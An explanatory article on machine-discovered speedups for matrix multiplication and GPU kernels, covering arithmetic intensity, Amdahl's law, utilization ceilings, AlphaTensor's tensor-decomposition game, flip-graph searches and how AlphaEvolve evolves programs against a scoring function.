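# Machine-discovered improvements to matrix multiplication, sorting and GPU kernels

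## How low-level code sets the cost of training

Computers spend much of their time repeating a few basic routines, such as multiplying matrices and sorting lists. Since 2022, several AI systems have searched automatically for faster versions of these routines. Google DeepMind built AlphaTensor to look for ways to multiply small matrices with fewer multiplications, AlphaDev to look for shorter sorting code, and AlphaEvolve to have language models rewrite programs while an automatic test scores each version. OpenAI has used AI to settle how the computation needed to multiply very large matrices grows with their size. Many groups also use language models to write code for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train most large neural networks. Some of the reported gains were large in theory but small in practice, and a few were not real.

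The value of a faster routine depends on the program that uses it. In most of these cases, that program trains a neural network, running the same few routines for weeks on thousands of chips.

### Kernels and matrix products

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix product, on a GPU or similar chip. Training software launches one kernel after another. Running these kernels takes up most of the time in a training step, and the chips spend the rest waiting for data or for each other.

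Nearly all the arithmetic in those kernels is matrix multiplication. A neural network layer holds a table of adjustable numbers, called weights, and computes each output by multiplying every input by a weight and adding up the results. Doing this for many sets of inputs at once is a single matrix multiplication. *All About Rooflines*, a 2025 chapter of the textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind researchers, calls a deep learning model "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications".

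Multiplying an M-by-K matrix by a K-by-N matrix the standard way takes MNK multiplications and about as many additions, or about 2MNK operations in total. Running a language model therefore takes about two operations per weight for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how the error would change with each layer's inputs and with each weight. This takes two more matrix products of the same size, bringing the total to about six operations per weight per token. Reflection AI's language model Beam, described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), applies 23.4 billion weights to each token and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens in its main training run, which therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

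The amount of arithmetic alone doesn't determine how long training takes. In *Data Movement Is All You Need*, Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020) profiled one layer of BERT, an early language model, as it trained on an NVIDIA V100 GPU. They sorted its operations into matrix products, normalizations (which rescale a set of numbers, either using their average and spread or to make them add up to one) and element-wise operations (which treat each number separately).

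| Operation | Share of arithmetic | Share of running time |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix products | 99.80% | 61.0% |
| Normalizations | 0.17% | 25.5% |
| Element-wise operations | 0.03% | 13.5% |

So 0.2% of the arithmetic took 39% of the time. The explanation lies in how a GPU gets its numbers.

### Arithmetic and memory on a GPU

A GPU consists of many identical processors with a shared memory system. The A100, an NVIDIA chip from 2020, has 108 of them. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*, the A100's main memory holds 80 gigabytes and delivers about 2 terabytes per second, and a 40-megabyte cache sits between that memory and the processors. Each processor also has its own small scratchpad, up to 228 kilobytes on the newer B200, and registers that hold the numbers in immediate use. Memory levels closer to the arithmetic units are faster and smaller. Some of the arithmetic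 units are Tensor Cores, which multiply small blocks of a matrix in a single instruction, often at ten or more times the rate of the general-purpose cores, according to MLC's *GPU Execution Model*, a chapter of a textbook that grew out of Carnegie Mellon University courses.

A kernel has to fetch its inputs from main memory, compute, and write the results back. Fetching takes (bytes moved) / (memory bandwidth), and computing takes (operations) / (peak arithmetic rate). A good kernel does both at once, so the longer of the two times determines how long it runs. The kernel is compute-bound if computing takes longer and memory-bound if fetching does. This depends on the kernel's arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves.

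A kernel on a B200 becomes compute-bound at roughly 250 operations per byte. MLC's *What Makes a Kernel Fast* gets this figure by dividing about 2,000 trillion operations per second by 8 trillion bytes per second. For the older V100, NVIDIA puts the threshold at 40 if the data come from the cache and 139 if they come from main memory. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs performs 315 operations per byte when it processes 512 examples at once, so it is compute-bound. With a single example, the figure drops to 1 because the kernel loads every weight and uses it only once. ReLU, an element-wise operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, performs 0.25. More efficient arithmetic would not speed up a ReLU kernel, since the arithmetic units are idle most of the time.

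Much of kernel writing consists of moving fewer bytes, and two techniques for this are common. The first, tiling, cuts a large matrix product into blocks that fit the chip's fast memory. Suppose every number takes 2 bytes, and a kernel computes a 16-by-16 block of the result. At each stage it loads a 16-by-64 piece of one matrix and a 64-by-16 piece of the other, 4,096 bytes in all, and performs 2 × 16 × 16 × 64 = 32,768 operations on them, or 8 per byte. With a 64-by-64 block, it loads 16,384 bytes per stage and performs 524,288 operations, or 32 per byte. Doubling the block's side quadruples the operations but only doubles the bytes loaded, so larger blocks use each loaded number more times. A kernel that fetched its inputs afresh for every entry of the result would perform half an operation per byte.

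By this count, a block would have to be about 500 wide to reach the B200's dividing line. Real kernels can use smaller blocks because the cache also lets neighbouring blocks share data. Bigger blocks also take up more scratchpad space and registers, which leaves less room for other work on the same processor. The best size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices, so it is a natural thing to search for.

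Operator fusion merges several operations into one kernel so that intermediate results don't have to be written to memory and read back. Suppose a program doubles each of a million 2-byte numbers and then applies ReLU. With two kernels, each kernel reads 2 megabytes and writes 2 megabytes, for a total of 8 megabytes of traffic. A fused kernel reads each number once, doubles it, applies ReLU and writes the result, for a total of 4 megabytes. The arithmetic is the same, but both operations are memory-bound, so the fused version takes about half the time.

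Fusion gains less when one of the operations is a large matrix product, because memory traffic then takes up a smaller share of the running time. Dao (2025), in *DSL for GPU Kernels & Automatic Kernel Authoring with LLMs*, reported that fusing a common matrix product with the operation after it gave a speedup (old running time divided by new) of 1.07x to 1.15x. Ivanov and colleagues combined fusion with better data layouts in memory and got speedups of 1.30x on a single BERT layer and 1.19x on the whole model.

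### From one kernel to the whole run

That kind of shrinkage follows a simple rule, Amdahl's law, which bears the name of the computer architect Gene Amdahl. Let the whole program take one unit of time, and let the part under improvement take a share f of it. The rest takes 1 - f and does not change. If the part becomes s times faster, it takes f/s, and the new total is

(1 - f) + f/s.

The overall speedup is 1 divided by this total, and the saving is f × (1 - 1/s).

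Speeding up a kernel can save no more than the share of training time that the kernel uses. If a hypothetical kernel accounts for 10% of a training run, doubling its speed reduces the total time to 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95 of the original, a saving of 5%, which is half the maximum. A hundredfold speedup would save 9.9%, and an infinitely fast kernel would save 10%, a speedup of 1.11x for the run. In AlphaEvolve's best-known result in this area, a 23% gain on a kernel similarly produced a 1% gain on the training run. TU Berlin's *GPU Architecture for the Programmer* gives the example of a program that can move 90% of its work to a GPU. However fast the GPU is, the whole program cannot get more than 10 times faster.

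The share f is therefore at least as important as s, and for matrix products it varies between models. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that matrix products take about 70% of execution time for Llama-3 405B, in which every weight acts on every token, but under 50% for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small sub-networks. Its matrix products are therefore smaller, and it spends more time sorting tokens, moving them between chips and launching kernels. If a search made every matrix product 1.1x faster, then by Amdahl's law execution time would fall by about 6.4% for Llama-3 405B and by less than 4.6% for DeepSeek-V3.

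The law assumes that the parts run one after another. On a modern cluster they overlap, and a kernel can then lengthen a training step by more than its own running time. Beam's engineers found that one normalization kernel occupied so many of the GPU's processors that the kernels exchanging data between chips could not run alongside it, and the whole system stalled. They replaced it with an existing kernel from another NVIDIA library, which was faster and left room for the communication. Each training step became 10% shorter, a very large gain for one memory-bound operation. Because of such stalls, a profile that lists each kernel's own time can understate f.

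### Utilization as a ceiling

How much could all such improvements add up to? The usual yardstick is hardware utilization, the fraction of a chip's peak arithmetic that a training run achieves. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) gives the standard formula:

utilization = (tokens per second × operations needed per token) / (peak operations per second).

The numerator includes only the operations that the model's mathematics requires, so a GPU that is busy moving data may score low even when a monitoring tool shows it as fully occupied.

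A training run that needs C operations on a chip with peak rate P takes at least C/P time. At utilization u, it takes C/(uP). If the mathematics and number precision stay fixed, better code can therefore speed up the run by a factor of at most 1/u, whether a person or a machine writes it.

Published values vary widely. Reflection AI reported 21% for Beam in steady running on 6,144 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, which puts the ceiling at about 4.8x. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, reported 56% on the older H100, for a ceiling of about 1.8x.

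Even these ceilings are too high, since no real program reaches the advertised peak. *How To Scale Your Model* puts the usual limit for the H100 and B200 at 80–85% of that peak. *Deep Ignorance* makes the same correction by replacing the advertised peak with the measured speed of the fastest matrix products on an H100. This raises its utilization to 70% and reduces the room for improvement to about 1.4x.

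Beam's larger gap is harder to interpret. Its 21% utilization corresponds to about 470 trillion operations per second on each chip, while NVIDIA's engineers reported 1,233 trillion on the GB300 for DeepSeek-V3, also a mixture-of-experts model. The comparison is loose because the models differ and NVIDIA's software supports 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, whereas Beam mostly used 16-bit. Still, it suggests that known engineering methods could close a fair part of Beam's gap before any machine search began. The utilization figure also excludes the 23% of Beam's 21.9-day main run that went to failures, restarts, repeated work and other uses of the cluster, which faster kernels would not have recovered.

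Lower precision raises a chip's peak throughput. Chips multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and the smaller numbers also halve memory traffic. Many teams still calculate utilization by dividing their throughput by the peak for BF16, the usual 16-bit format, after switching to a smaller one. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), which trains with 4-bit numbers, does this openly and notes that its utilization can exceed 100%. A percentage calculated this way measures useful throughput but no longer shows how much room is left for improvement.

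A different algorithm can also move the ceiling. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and web search, estimates that its training reached a given quality about 4.2x sooner than a standard recipe would have. It attributes 1.5x to 8-bit precision and related systems work, 1.4x to a form of attention (the step in which tokens draw on one another) mostly limited to nearby tokens, 1.8x to an optimizer that needs fewer training steps, and 1.1x to moving the normalizations. These are the team's own estimates, and the 1.1x rests on exploratory evidence. Most of the 4.2x came from changing the computation, which the 1/u limit assumes stays the same. Such changes also alter the results, so someone has to check that the model still learns properly. With 8-bit numbers, the team had to suppress extreme values inside the network to keep training stable.

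### What a search can change

Automated searches have tried to speed up computation at different levels. AlphaTensor tried to reduce the number of operations. The ordinary method multiplies two 2-by-2 matrices with eight multiplications, and Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that seven are enough. A scheme like Strassen's brings the operation count below 2MNK, so it could outpace even the ordinary method running at full utilization. But it also needs more additions and more data movement, which on a GPU can take longer than the multiplication it saves.

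AlphaDev worked on the instructions that carry out the operations. A processor can usually compute the same function with many sequences of instructions, some shorter or faster than others.

Most work on GPU kernels is about how to arrange the computation on the chip: which block sizes to use, which operations to fuse, and in what order to load, compute and store. A simple kernel loads a block, multiplies it, stores the result and starts on the next. A better one loads the next block and stores the previous result while the Tensor Cores multiply the current one. Both give the same answer, apart from rounding. Human experts already do this well, and ordinary tools do it only fairly well. In a rough comparison that Dao presented, PyTorch's automatic compiler reaches 70–80% of the best performance on compute-bound kernels and about 90% on memory-bound ones, while learning to write hand-tuned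 code takes weeks or months. A search that only matched the experts could therefore produce kernels up to 1.4 times as fast as the compiler's, which is one reason the choice of baseline matters so much in kernel benchmarks.

The idea of having a machine do such work is much older than language models. Superoptimization, the search for the fastest program equivalent to a given one, dates from 1987. That year, Massalin's *Superoptimizer* described a program that tried every possible sequence of instructions in order of length, starting with one instruction, until one matched the original. It searched for the shortest program rather than the fastest, but the shortest was usually fast too.

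Massalin's main example was the sign function, which returns 1, 0 or -1 for a positive, zero or negative number. A compiler of the day needed nine instructions, and clever programmers could do it in six. The search found a four-instruction version with no comparisons or jumps. The first instruction adds the number to itself, which pushes its sign bit into the carry flag, a one-bit register that addition and subtraction use. The second subtracts another register from itself and then subtracts the carry, leaving -1 in that register if the number was negative and 0 otherwise. The third negates the doubled number, which sets the carry unless the number was zero. The last doubles the other register and adds the carry. A negative number gives -2 + 1 = -1, zero gives 0, and a positive number gives 0 + 1 = 1.

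Fast checking made this possible. A full logical comparison of two programs could check about 40 candidates per second. Massalin instead ran each candidate on a few well-chosen inputs, which nearly all wrong programs fail immediately, and tested 50,000 per second. Massalin inspected the survivors by hand and had yet to find an incorrect one. But the number of candidates grows exponentially with program length, and searching for a 12-instruction program already took several hours.

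*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes its system as an "LLM code superoptimization agent", where LLM stands for large language model. The system works on programs of up to hundreds of lines, which is far too long to try every possible program, so language models propose changes and the system builds on the versions that score well. Massalin's search could rule out every shorter program built from its allowed instructions, but AlphaEvolve offers no such guarantee. Whether its output is correct and fast depends on how well the user's scoring function tests for both.

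## AlphaTensor and small matrix multiplication

AlphaTensor looked for new schemes of the kind Strassen found in 1969. Strassen's own scheme is short enough to write out in full.

### Strassen's seven products

Number the entries of a 2-by-2 matrix from left to right and top to bottom, so that the first matrix has a₁ and a₂ in its top row and a₃ and a₄ below them. The ordinary method computes the top-left entry of the result as c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃. The other three entries also take two multiplications each, which makes eight. Strassen's method computes seven products of sums and combines them:

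| Product | Added to | Subtracted from |
|---|---|---|
| m₁ = (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄) | c₁, c₄ | |
| m₂ = (a₃ + a₄)b₁ | c₃ | c₄ |
| m₃ = a₁(b₂ − b₄) | c₂, c₄ | |
| m₄ = a₄(b₃ − b₁) | c₁, c₃ | |
| m₅ = (a₁ + a₂)b₄ | c₂ | c₁ |
| m₆ = (a₃ − a₁)(b₁ + b₂) | c₄ | |
| m₇ = (a₂ − a₄)(b₃ + b₄) | c₁ | |

So c₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇. Multiplying out the brackets gives

(a₁b₁ + a₁b₄ + a₄b₁ + a₄b₄) + (a₄b₃ − a₄b₁) − (a₁b₄ + a₂b₄) + (a₂b₃ + a₂b₄ − a₄b₃ − a₄b₄).

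Everything cancels except a₁b₁ + a₂b₃, which is the right answer.

The method needs 18 additions and subtractions where the ordinary one needs 4, so it is a poor way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices of numbers. But it never changes the order of the factors in a product, so it still works when the entries are themselves matrices. Cutting a large matrix into four blocks turns it into a 2-by-2 matrix of blocks. Multiplying two large blocks takes far more computation than adding them, so avoiding one of the eight block multiplications outweighs the extra additions if the blocks are big enough.

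Each of the seven block products is itself a matrix multiplication, so the same trick can be applied to it. If the matrices have side n = 2ᵏ, k rounds of splitting reduce everything to single numbers, with 7ᵏ multiplications in total. For n = 1,024, that is about 282 million multiplications, compared with 1.07 billion for the ordinary method. Since 7ᵏ equals n raised to the power log₂7, the number of multiplications grows as about n^2.81, and the number of additions grows at the same rate. This power of n is called the exponent, and it is 3 for the ordinary method.

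By the same reasoning, any scheme that multiplies n-by-n matrices with R multiplications, without swapping the order of any product, gives an exponent of log R / log n. A 4-by-4 scheme therefore beats Strassen's exponent only if it uses fewer than 49 multiplications, the number that two rounds of Strassen's algorithm use. A 5-by-5 scheme would have to use 91 or fewer to beat it, and the record before AlphaTensor was 98.

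### Schemes as sums of simple tensors

A tensor, in this context, is a three-dimensional array of numbers. The tensor for multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices is 4 by 4 by 4, and its three dimensions correspond to the entries of the first matrix (a), the second matrix (b) and the result (c). A position holds a 1 if the product of its a and b entries is a term in its c entry, and a 0 otherwise. For example, (a₁, b₁, c₁) holds a 1 because a₁b₁ is a term in c₁. Eight of the 64 positions hold a 1, one for each multiplication in the ordinary method.

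Each of Strassen's products also corresponds to a 4-by-4-by-4 array. For example, three lists describe the product m₃ = a₁(b₂ − b₄), which is added into c₂ and c₄: u = (1, 0, 0, 0) for the a's, v = (0, 1, 0, −1) for the b's and w = (0, 1, 0, 1) for the c's. Multiplying one number from each list, in every combination, gives the array's entries, only four of which are nonzero. An array built from three lists in this way is called a rank-one tensor.

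One of those four places is (a₁, b₄, c₂), where m₃ leaves an unwanted −1. The array for m₅ has a +1 there, which cancels it. All seven arrays add up to the tensor for 2-by-2 multiplication.

Every way of writing the multiplication tensor as a sum of rank-one tensors gives a multiplication scheme with one multiplication per term, and vice versa. The smallest number of terms is the tensor rank. Strassen's scheme for 2-by-2 matrices uses seven multiplications, and Shmuel Winograd proved soon after its discovery that six are not enough, so the rank is 7.

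For most other sizes, nobody knows the rank. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022), which introduced AlphaTensor, notes that the rank is unknown even for 3-by-3 matrices. It also notes that finding short sums for three-dimensional tensors is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in general. Earlier searches used pencil and paper, numerical optimization, or solvers for logical formulas. Numerical optimization tends to give approximate sums, and making them exact often takes much expert work.

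### A game that ends at zero

AlphaTensor treats the search as a single-player game. The board starts as the multiplication tensor for the chosen size. On each move, the player chooses three vectors, u, v and w, and the corresponding rank-one tensor is subtracted from the board. The game ends when every entry is zero, or after 125 moves. Each move loses one point, so clearing the board in 49 moves scores −49. A player who runs out of moves loses additional points based on an upper bound on the rank of the remaining tensor.

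The numbers in the lists come from a fixed set, usually −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. For 4-by-4 matrices the three lists contain 48 numbers, so there are 5⁴⁸ (about 3.6 × 10³³) possible moves, compared with a few hundred in Go.

Every game that reaches zero yields a correct algorithm. If a game reaches zero in R moves, the multiplication tensor equals the sum of the R rank-one tensors subtracted from it, and that sum is a scheme with R multiplications. The arithmetic uses whole numbers, so there is no rounding error. Unlike Massalin's search, which relied on test inputs, this one needs no tests because the identity holds for all matrices. A weak player gets a scheme that has too many multiplications but is still correct. A finished game doesn't show that the scheme is the shortest possible.

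AlphaTensor's player is based on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself Go, chess and shogi. A neural network takes the current board and the last few moves as input, and predicts a probability distribution over next moves and a range of scores for the rest of the game. There are too many possible moves to list, so the program samples 32 from the distribution. For the score, it uses the average of the top quarter of the predicted range. Such an optimistic estimate would be reckless in chess, where an opponent could exploit it, but here there is no opponent and only the best game counts.

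Before each move, the program looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search. It explores several hundred continuations (800 for most of the training), favoring moves that have a high predicted score, that the network rates as likely, and that it has not yet tried often. When a continuation reaches a new position, the network scores that position and suggests moves from it, and the program updates its estimates for all the moves that led there. After the search, it plays one of the moves it explored most. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the game's score, which improves later searches. Learning from the scores of one's own attempts is called reinforcement learning.

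An untrained network would rarely solve the game in a useful number of moves, so the team also gave it worked examples. Splitting a tensor into rank-one terms is hard, but building a tensor from such terms is easy. The team generated 5 million tensors with known solutions by choosing random lists and adding up their rank-one tensors. Although these random tensors look rather different from multiplication tensors, training on both worked much better than training on either alone.

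The other main trick was to change the basis, which rewrites the problem in different coordinates. This produces a different-looking tensor with the same rank, and any solution converts back into a scheme for ordinary matrices. AlphaTensor played in 100,000 randomly chosen bases as well as the original one, and only had to succeed in one of them. Converting back could also produce coefficients outside the set permitted in moves, such as the −3 or −4 in some of its 4-by-4 schemes.

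To find out how much each part of the system mattered, Fawzi and colleagues removed one part at a time and reran the search for 4-by-4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic. The full system reached 49 multiplications. It reached 58 without the changes of basis, 60 without any games of its own, and only 64 without the worked examples, the same number as the ordinary method.

Training a single network on many matrix sizes also helped. In arithmetic modulo 2, that network found a 4-by-4 scheme with 47 multiplications, while a network trained only on 4-by-4 matrices got no lower than 49. Training took about a week, with 64 Google TPU cores updating the network and 1,600 copies of the player generating games.

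### Results by size

The team ran the search in ordinary arithmetic and in arithmetic modulo 2, which has only the numbers 0 and 1 and in which 1 + 1 = 0. The comparison that Fawzi and colleagues published covers 20 combinations of matrix sizes with sides from 2 to 5. AlphaTensor matched the best known number of multiplications on 15 of them and improved on the other five in at least one kind of arithmetic:

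| Matrices | Best before | AlphaTensor, modulo 2 | AlphaTensor, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×4 by 4×5 | 48 | 47 | 47 |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | 49 | 47 | 49 |
| 4×4 by 4×5 | 64 | 63 | 63 |
| 4×5 by 5×5 | 80 | 76 | 76 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | 98 | 96 | 98 |

The 47-multiplication scheme got the most attention, because nobody had improved on two rounds of Strassen's algorithm for 4-by-4 matrices in more than fifty years. Applied recursively, it lowers the exponent from 2.81 to 2.78. But it is only valid modulo 2, which is not the arithmetic neural networks use. Modulo 2, any term that appears twice vanishes, so a scheme can rely on cancellations that fail for ordinary numbers. The team tried to repair its 47-multiplication schemes by changing some of the 1s to −1s, but a logic solver proved that no choice of signs would work. In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a 48-multiplication scheme that is not limited to arithmetic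 modulo 2.

The 76-multiplication scheme for 4×5 by 5×5 matrices works for ordinary numbers and saves 5% of the multiplications, but it doesn't beat Strassen on large matrices. Combining it with its two rotated versions (5×5 by 5×4, and 5×4 by 4×5) gives a way to multiply 100-by-100 matrices with 76³ = 438,976 multiplications, an exponent of 2.82. Strassen's exponent is 2.81, and every other new ordinary-arithmetic record in the table is also above that. The new schemes are still improvements for their own shapes, and small schemes can be combined into schemes for larger matrices. The team used such combinations to improve the known count for more than 70 larger sizes, with sides up to 12.

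AlphaTensor also found many schemes that tied the record. The only known 49-multiplication scheme for 4-by-4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic had been Strassen's scheme applied twice. AlphaTensor found over 14,000 more, and no symmetry of the problem turns one of them into another. Schemes with the same number of multiplications can differ in their number of additions and their rounding errors, so a large collection gives users some choice.

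In one case, researchers derived a general method from schemes AlphaTensor had found for multiplying small skew-symmetric matrices by a vector. A skew-symmetric matrix is one whose entries change sign when reflected across the diagonal. The researchers noticed a pattern in the schemes and proved that it works for any size n with (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications, whereas earlier methods needed about n². For n = 10 the new count is 54, and for large n no method can do substantially better.

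### Running time on a GPU and a TPU

In a separate experiment, Fawzi and colleagues changed the reward so that AlphaTensor would look for schemes that ran fast on a particular chip, either NVIDIA's V100 GPU or Google's TPU v2.

The task was to multiply two matrices of side 8,192. Each scheme divided each matrix into a 4-by-4 grid of blocks of side 2,048, combined the blocks once according to its own recipe, and used the chip's usual matrix routine to compute the block products. When AlphaTensor finished a game, a separate machine compiled the scheme, timed it, and sent back a bonus based on its speed relative to two rounds of Strassen. The network received no description of the hardware.

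Timing was difficult because the GPU changes its clock speed as it runs, and simple repeated measurements of one scheme's speed advantage over Strassen's method ranged from 4% to 11.6%. The team therefore timed the two methods alternately and took the ratio. For the final figures, it fixed the GPU's clock speed and took the median of 200 runs.

The baseline for those figures was the standard matrix product on the same chip, which on the GPU means NVIDIA's cuBLAS library. *Optimizing Matrix Multiplication*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the GPU result as 8.5% faster, a speedup of 1.085x. Two rounds of Strassen, with no search at all, already gave about 1.042x. On the TPU, Fawzi and colleagues also tuned a second scheme for matrices of side 16,384 and tested both across a range of sizes:

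| Side of matrix | Strassen twice | Tuned for 8,192 | Tuned for 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 1.066x | 1.103x | 1.090x |
| 12,288 | 1.089x | 1.139x | 1.130x |
| 16,384 | 1.072x | 1.112x | 1.135x |
| 20,480 | 1.084x | 1.139x | 1.158x |

For matrices of side 8,192, about half of the gain on the GPU and nearly two-thirds of the gain on the TPU came from Strassen's 1969 method. The algorithms found by the search were roughly 1.04x as fast as that method on the GPU and 1.03x as fast on the TPU. DeepMind's announcement, *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* (2022), describes the tuned algorithms as 10–20% faster than the ones in common use. The total gains measured at side 8,192, the size the search targeted, were at or just below the bottom of that range.

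The speedups are much smaller than the multiplication count suggests. A scheme with 49 block products instead of 64 would run 1.31x as fast if only the block products took time, but the extra additions, which are memory-bound, cancel most of that gain.

The winning schemes contain more additions than Strassen's, but they ran faster because XLA, the compiler that turned them into code for the chip, could fuse their operations more efficiently. In *Matrix multiply breakthrough, AlphaTensor (could also do for other algorithms)*, a discussion on the Julia programming language forum, one participant wondered whether the search had just found an arrangement that XLA happened to compile well. Another noted that a single round of Strassen was already known to give a 10–20% speedup on matrices of around 10,000 rows. The researchers did not write custom GPU code for either the new schemes or Strassen's,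 so it is hard to know how much of the advantage would remain if experts tuned both. A scheme tuned for one chip also did less well on the other.

There are other reasons for caution about what this would mean for training. The GPU test used 32-bit numbers, which the V100's Tensor Cores don't accept as inputs, whereas most training uses those units with 16-bit or smaller numbers. Tensor Cores speed up multiplication, so each multiplication avoided saves less time relative to the time spent on additions. The timings also left out splitting the matrices into blocks and reassembling the result, on the grounds that well-written code could make these steps take almost no time. They covered only isolated matrix products, not a full training run.

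### Flip graphs

Three days after the AlphaTensor paper came out, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer of Johannes Kepler University Linz improved on one of its results. The title of their note, *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm* (2022), consists of the initials of AlphaTensor's thirteen authors. They reduced AlphaTensor's scheme for 5-by-5 matrices modulo 2 from 96 multiplications to 95. They also found their own 47-multiplication scheme for 4-by-4 matrices, starting from the ordinary method, which uses 64.

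Kauers and Moosbauer did this without a neural network. Their method, described in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (2022), makes small random changes to a scheme that is already correct. Suppose a scheme computes two products that share a factor, adding x·y to output c and x·z to output d. It can replace x·y with x·(y + z), add that to c, and subtract x·z from c to compensate. This change, called a flip, leaves both outputs and the number of products the same.

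A single flip leaves the number of multiplications unchanged, but a series of flips can make one product redundant. If the scheme now computes x·y, x·z and x·(y + z), for example, the third product is the sum of the first two and can be removed, a step called a reduction. The flip graph consists of all correct schemes for a given matrix size, linked by flips and reductions, and the search is a random walk through it. For 2-by-2 matrices modulo 2, Strassen's method is just eight steps from the ordinary one if schemes that differ only by a symmetry are counted as one.

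Larger graphs are too big to map, but reductions are common enough for random walks to find. For 3-by-3 matrices, more than 95% of walks of up to 10 million steps got from 27 multiplications down to 23, the record since 1976, but none reached 22. For larger sizes, Kauers and Moosbauer collected 20,000 schemes with the same number of multiplications, started new walks from random members of that pool to find schemes with one fewer, and repeated the process. They worked modulo 2 because products share factors more often when there are fewer possible factors.

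To get schemes for ordinary numbers, they then tried to lift their results from arithmetic modulo 2 to modulo 4, then modulo 8 and so on, until they could read off whole-number or fractional coefficients. Each stage only requires solving linear equations. None of their more than 100,000 different 47-multiplication schemes could be lifted even to modulo 4. Other schemes could be lifted, and the method beat AlphaTensor on two sizes in both kinds of arithmetic. For multiplying a 4×4 matrix by a 4×5 matrix, it used 60 multiplications modulo 2 and 62 in ordinary arithmetic, compared with AlphaTensor's 63 in both. For two 5×5 matrices, it used 95 and 97, compared with 96 and 98.

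Later papers improved the walk, which can get stuck among schemes from which no series of flips leads to a reduction. *Adaptive Flip Graph Algorithm for Matrix Multiplication* (Arai, Ichikawa and Hukushima, 2023) added a step that escapes by temporarily raising the number of multiplications by one. *Flip Graphs with Symmetry and New Matrix Multiplication Schemes* (2025) narrowed the search by applying the same changes to whole groups of symmetric terms at once. *Exploring Commutative Matrix Multiplication Schemes via Flip Graphs* (2025) used an improved search to reproduce Kauers and Moosbauer's original results in under an hour on a laptop.

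Deep learning was apparently not needed for most of these records. The tests in which AlphaTensor got worse without its training show that its game is too hard to play well without a good network, but not that the underlying problem is too hard to solve without one. In the game, the player builds a scheme from nothing and has no correct algorithm until the last move, while the random walk has a correct algorithm at every step and only has to shorten it.

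Starting from the ordinary 5-by-5 method, Kauers and Moosbauer's walks got no lower than 97 multiplications modulo 2, one more than AlphaTensor's 96. They reached 95 only by starting from AlphaTensor's scheme, which then took seconds. AlphaTensor also showed that 4-by-4 matrices were worth trying. Kauers told Quanta Magazine, for *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication*, that the pair had skipped that size because they assumed nothing could beat two rounds of Strassen. Once they knew otherwise, they found a 47-multiplication scheme unrelated to AlphaTensor's after a week of computing.

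## AlphaEvolve and multiplying 4 by 4 matrices with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced on May 14, 2025, searches for computer programs, whereas AlphaTensor and the flip-graph walks searched for multiplication schemes directly. AlphaEvolve can therefore work on any problem where an automatic test can score a program's output. One of its first results was a scheme that multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs when applied twice.

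### How AlphaEvolve works

A person supplies a starting program and a scoring function. Comments in the program mark the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. These parts only have to run, so they can be as simple as functions that always return the same number. The scoring function runs a candidate program and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. The person can also give the language models background, such as a description of the problem, equations or research papers.

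AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps, with many candidates in progress at once:

1. Pick a program from a database to improve, plus a few other good programs for ideas.
2. Put the programs, their scores and some instructions into a prompt.
3. Ask a language model for changes. It usually replies with edits, each of which gives a passage of the current code and its replacement.
4. Apply the edits and run the scoring function on the new program.
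5. Add the new program and its scores to the database.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later account of AlphaEvolve's use in mathematics, compares this loop to natural selection. The language model supplies the mutations, and the scoring function measures fitness. In older evolutionary search, people had to write the rules for altering programs by hand, which is hard to do well. A language model can instead try changes that a programmer might make.

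Novikov and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. The database keeps a variety of programs because a search that kept only the best one could get stuck on variations of a single idea. Scoring one program can take around 100 hours of computing, so AlphaEvolve runs quick tests first and runs harder tests only on the promising programs. FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, worked in a similar way but changed a single function of up to 10–20 lines and used millions of model responses, whereas AlphaEvolve needs only thousands.

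The loop runs by itself, but setting it up can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that experts spent many months refining their problem set-ups before the system reliably moved toward valid solutions.

### Which parts matter

Novikov and colleagues tested the system on the matrix multiplication problem by weakening it in five ways:

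- The model always received the original starting program, so improvements could not build on each other.
- The prompt contained no background on the problem.
- A single small language model replaced the mix of models.
- The models could change only one function of the program instead of the whole file.
- The models no longer helped to write their own instructions.

Each weakened version did worse than the full system. The first two changes also worsened results on a second problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. The published graphs show a combined score for all the matrix sizes, so it is unclear how many multiplications each part saved. The tests compare only versions of AlphaEvolve, so they don't show whether another method, such as flip graphs, would have achieved more with the same computing time.

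The general method works outside Google too. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same type, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems.

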